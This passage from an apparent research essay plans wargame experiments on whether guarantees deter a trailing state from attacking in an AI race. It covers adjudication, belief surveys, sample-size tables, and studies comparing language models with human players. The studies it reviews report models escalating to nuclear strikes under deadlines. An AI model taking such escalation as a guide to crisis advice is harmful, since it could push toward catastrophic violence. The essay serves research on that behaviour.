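Adjudication is harder to get right, because a facilitator who expects teams without a guarantee to attack may make their situation sound worse or their first cyber operation a little easier. The researchers can't hide the condition from the facilitator, since the players will talk about the treaty, but they can divide the job. The facilitator reads a script and passes on the teams' written orders. Someone elsewhere receives the orders with any mention of the treaty removed and looks up the odds in a fixed table. Two more people, who also don't know the condition, decide separately whether each order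 meets the definition of an attack, and the researchers report how often the two disagreed.

The adjudicator's rulings could bias the main result only in the turns before a team commits its first order to attack.

### Asking about beliefs before the move

Before giving orders each turn, every player on the trailing side could privately answer four questions. How likely is the leader to gain a decisive advantage? If it does, how likely is it to end our independence? How likely is an attack to stop the leader? How much would we lose in the war? These are the four quantities in the earlier model of when attacking looks better than waiting. If the facilitators are right, the guarantee should lower players' answers to the second question and so reduce attacks. If there are fewer attacks but those answers don't fall, the guarantee is working in some other way.

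The questions may influence players' decisions, so half the teams in each condition could answer them just after committing their orders. The researchers could then check whether being asked first changes the attack rate. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used a similar procedure in nuclear crisis games between language models, where each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move before choosing its own. People could do the same, but they would tire of it sooner.

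Whether an attack would work is as important a question as the one about independence. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a three-hour game with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team played the cabinet of a fictional nuclear state in a territorial crisis with an equally strong rival. The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions. Some teams had a cyber weapon that could probably stop the rival from launching nuclear weapons, some learned that the rival had such a weapon against them, some were in both positions, and some were in neither. Nobody played the rival or adjudicated. Each team wrote a plan and chose from 16 actions, first for a tense crisis and then for an invasion in which the rival was considering a nuclear strike.

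No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. In the second, 9% did, and all of them had the cyber weapon. Among teams with the cyber weapon, 21% of those that weren't vulnerable themselves used nuclear weapons, compared with 11% of those that were. Teams that were vulnerable and didn't have the cyber weapon never used nuclear weapons, and about half of their players said the vulnerability had made them more restrained. Players also had a lot of faith in hacking, and in the second crisis just over 30% of the teams without the cyber weapon wrote one into their plans anyway.

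Confidence seems to have been more dangerous than fear in these games, which is some evidence against the facilitators' explanation. But the vulnerable teams weren't losing a race, and some of them doubted that their own nuclear weapons would still work. In Intelligence Rising, the trailing side often has more cyber power than the leader, so it may attack partly because it is confident that it can. Researchers who asked only about fear would miss that.

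### Finding the right players

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has run a controlled game. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two exercises in early 2023 with 29 people who each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They played a nuclear state whose rival threatened a small ally. The rival followed a script and escalated regardless of what the players did. One randomly chosen group knew how far the rival had built AI into its armed forces and government, and the other didn't.

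In the first round, the group that knew about its AI and the group that didn't each chose from 24 responses, and they showed no significant difference in how hard they pressed the rival. Their estimates of the nuclear risk in later rounds didn't differ significantly either. But in the third round, after the rival launched large conventional strikes, the group that didn't know about its AI chose a stronger conventional response. Some of its players argued for "escalating to de-escalate".

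So uncertainty about a rival's AI may make a war worse once it has begun, without making anyone quicker to start one. The evidence is weak, though, partly because players in the same room discussed the crisis together, so their choices weren't independent. CSIS also reports at least six comparisons between the groups, and only one was significant. If AI knowledge made no difference to any of the six, and the tests were independent, there would be a 26% chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level. CSIS wants more observations and more players from outside the United States.

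Chinese players would be particularly useful in a game about a Chinese–American race. Serving officials are unlikely to take part, so researchers might start with retired officials, scholars and people from AI companies, and have a Chinese partner run the sessions in Chinese. These sessions would be more politically sensitive than running a game about tokens in Nanjing.

CSIS and Schneider and colleagues both set their games in fictional countries so that players' opinions of real ones wouldn't affect the result. But a former Chinese official playing a fictional state has less opportunity to use the knowledge they were recruited for. Using the real countries seems better here, even though those opinions could then affect the result.

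Researchers should split each kind of player evenly between the conditions. If most of the former officials had a guarantee and most of the students didn't, a difference in attacks could be due to who was playing rather than to the guarantee.

### How many games it would take

Suppose that half of the trailing teams attack without a guarantee and a quarter attack with one. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a test at the 5% level. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two attack rates and *p* is their average, the number of games needed in each condition is approximately:

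*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With rates of 0.5 and 0.25, the formula gives 57.7, so the experiment needs 58 games per condition, or 116 in all. The number of games needed depends heavily on how much difference the guarantee makes.

| Attack rate without a guarantee | Attack rate with one | Games per condition | Games in all |
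|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 20 | 40 |
| 50% | 25% | 58 | 116 |
| 56.6% | 44.3% | 259 | 518 |
| 50% | 40% | 388 | 776 |

The third row uses the rates that Abbink and colleagues found with and without a binding promise. Intelligence Rising produced 43 usable games in about four years. At that pace, 116 games would take almost 11 years and 518 would take about 48. Even if the organisers had split their 43 games evenly between two conditions, they could have reliably detected only a very large effect, such as a fall from 50% to about 11%.

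### Shorter games and single decisions

The claim is about the endgame, so researchers could start the game there. Players would read a short history of the race, take over a state that is already behind, and play for about an hour. One group could play four games in a day.

Four games by the same group provide less evidence than four games by different groups, because an aggressive group will tend to be aggressive every time. If the correlation between a group's games is 0.3, the number of games must be multiplied by 1 + 3 × 0.3, or 1.9. The experiment would then need about 222 short games, which would fit into 56 sessions, compared with 116 sessions of the full game. Players of the short game would miss the ten years in which the two sides learn whether to trust each other. They might also care less about a lead they never saw shrinking, and a group harmed in its first game might seek revenge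 in the second.

Scripting the leader reduces the number of players even more, because each game then needs only one team. With five players to a team, 116 games would take 580 people, the same number Schneider and colleagues recruited for their 115 teams. They needed about two years and eleven locations, so the experiment would take a lot of time and effort, but it is clearly possible.

Teams can't negotiate with a scripted opponent, so a team may attack because it has no way to ask for a deal. Letting players message each other reduced preventive wars in the Nanjing experiment. In Chupilkin's games between models, it cut the share that ended in attack from 65% to 42.5%.

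Single decisions cost even less to collect. Abbink and colleagues got 800 decisions from 80 students for the ordinary version of their game, in one-hour sessions that paid each student about $10 on average. These are weaker evidence than 800 independent decisions would be, because the students came in eight groups whose members played one another repeatedly. The students were also fighting over 20 tokens, without the fear that their country would cease to exist.

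Researchers can instead use a written scenario to create the fear. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a forum post about a survey experiment, describes a scenario in which the reader's national security team sees a plausible existential threat and unanimously recommends an immediate military strike. 38% of the participants who read it authorised the strike. To test the claim, a second group would have to read the same text with a smaller threat. This could be done online in an afternoon with a few hundred people. But readers who agree with a unanimous recommendation don't have to come up with the idea of attacking, argue for it or face a rival's response.

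A sensible programme would start with such a survey to see whether the wording of the guarantee matters, and spend most of its money on short endgames with live opponents. A few full-length games could then show whether players behave the same way after hours of building or losing trust.

### Language models as cheap players

Language models can play thousands of games, which would solve the problem of having too few games if the models made the same choices as the people they stand in for. Several researchers have now tested whether they do.

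Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, gave the same crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts in 48 teams and to three older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9, so the more capable models were less like the experts on this measure. When the researchers had the models simulate discussions within a team, the simulated players agreed with one another in what the paper calls "farcical harmony". Making the players pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" had no significant effect on their decisions. This is a serious flaw if the models are to stand in for human leaders, whose characters presumably affect whether they go to war.

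Newer models have done no better at matching people's choices in a simulated crisis. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, with students at American universities in four simulations. The models made the same choice as the students in 25% to 54% of cases in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so choosing at random would have matched the students about 17% to 33% of the time.

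The set-up greatly affects how aggressive the models are. In Payne's 21 games, published in February 2026, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played against one another. No model gave way to its opponent, and deadlines changed their behaviour sharply. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline but 75% of those with one, and became willing to launch strategic nuclear attacks when it was losing and time was running out. Its position then looks very much like that of the trailing side in an AI race.

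League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (War on the Rocks, September 2026) reports that Payne's models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. League and Dawson expected something similar from their own AI players, which represented two nuclear states with a border dispute. The players kept finding ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear war broke out only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. They suspect that a game's objectives cause the escalation, whereas Panda and Reddie blame the large amount of writing on coercion and deterrence in the models' training data. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and admit that they can't tell which explanation is right. Their players could also write their own moves, while Payne's chose from a list.

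*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 game at George Mason University in which ChatGPT 4.0, already an old model by then, played Russia against 15 military representatives of NATO countries. The crisis began with a Russian drilling platform in Norwegian waters. The AI put steady pressure on the alliance with export bans, staged media footage and deniable underwater operations, and the NATO players found much of this realistic. But it never made a nuclear threat, and experts on Russia thought it more measured than the Kremlin. One likely reason is that its instructions penalized escalation. No human team played Russia for comparison.

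One set of instructions produced nuclear war in nearly every game, and another produced a Russia that never mentioned its nuclear weapons. A researcher who used models to estimate how often a trailing government would attack could therefore get almost any answer by rewriting the prompt, perhaps without realising it. Running ten thousand games would make the estimate more precise but no more accurate. Chupilkin warns against applying his results to states. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that even a model able to mirror human decisions in a war game would capture how weird people are.

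Models are still useful for testing the game before people play it. If they attack in every run, with or without a guarantee, the rules probably make attacking too attractive. They can also show whether the outcome depends on one careless sentence in the scenario. Letting models adjudicate as well as play would be unwise, because the same model would then decide what a state attempts and what happens as a result. *Position* (Matlin, 2026) lists escalation through adjudication among five ways such games can fail, and argues that no such game should influence policy without a safety case that outsiders can audit.

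The models' behaviour also matters for its own sake if governments ask them for advice in a crisis. But all the models in these studies are older than the best ones of late 2026, so researchers would have to repeat the comparison with people for each new generation.

League and Dawson's result suggests one more change to the experiment with human players. In each condition, half the teams could have the usual victory conditions, and the other half only a description of what their government values. That makes four groups of 29 games, and the total of 116 would still be enough to test each change, as long as the effect of one doesn't depend much on the other. If removing the victory conditions cuts attacks and adding a guarantee doesn't, the game's scoring is a better explanation than fear. If the guarantee cuts attacks even among teams without victory conditions, that would support the facilitators'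 explanation.
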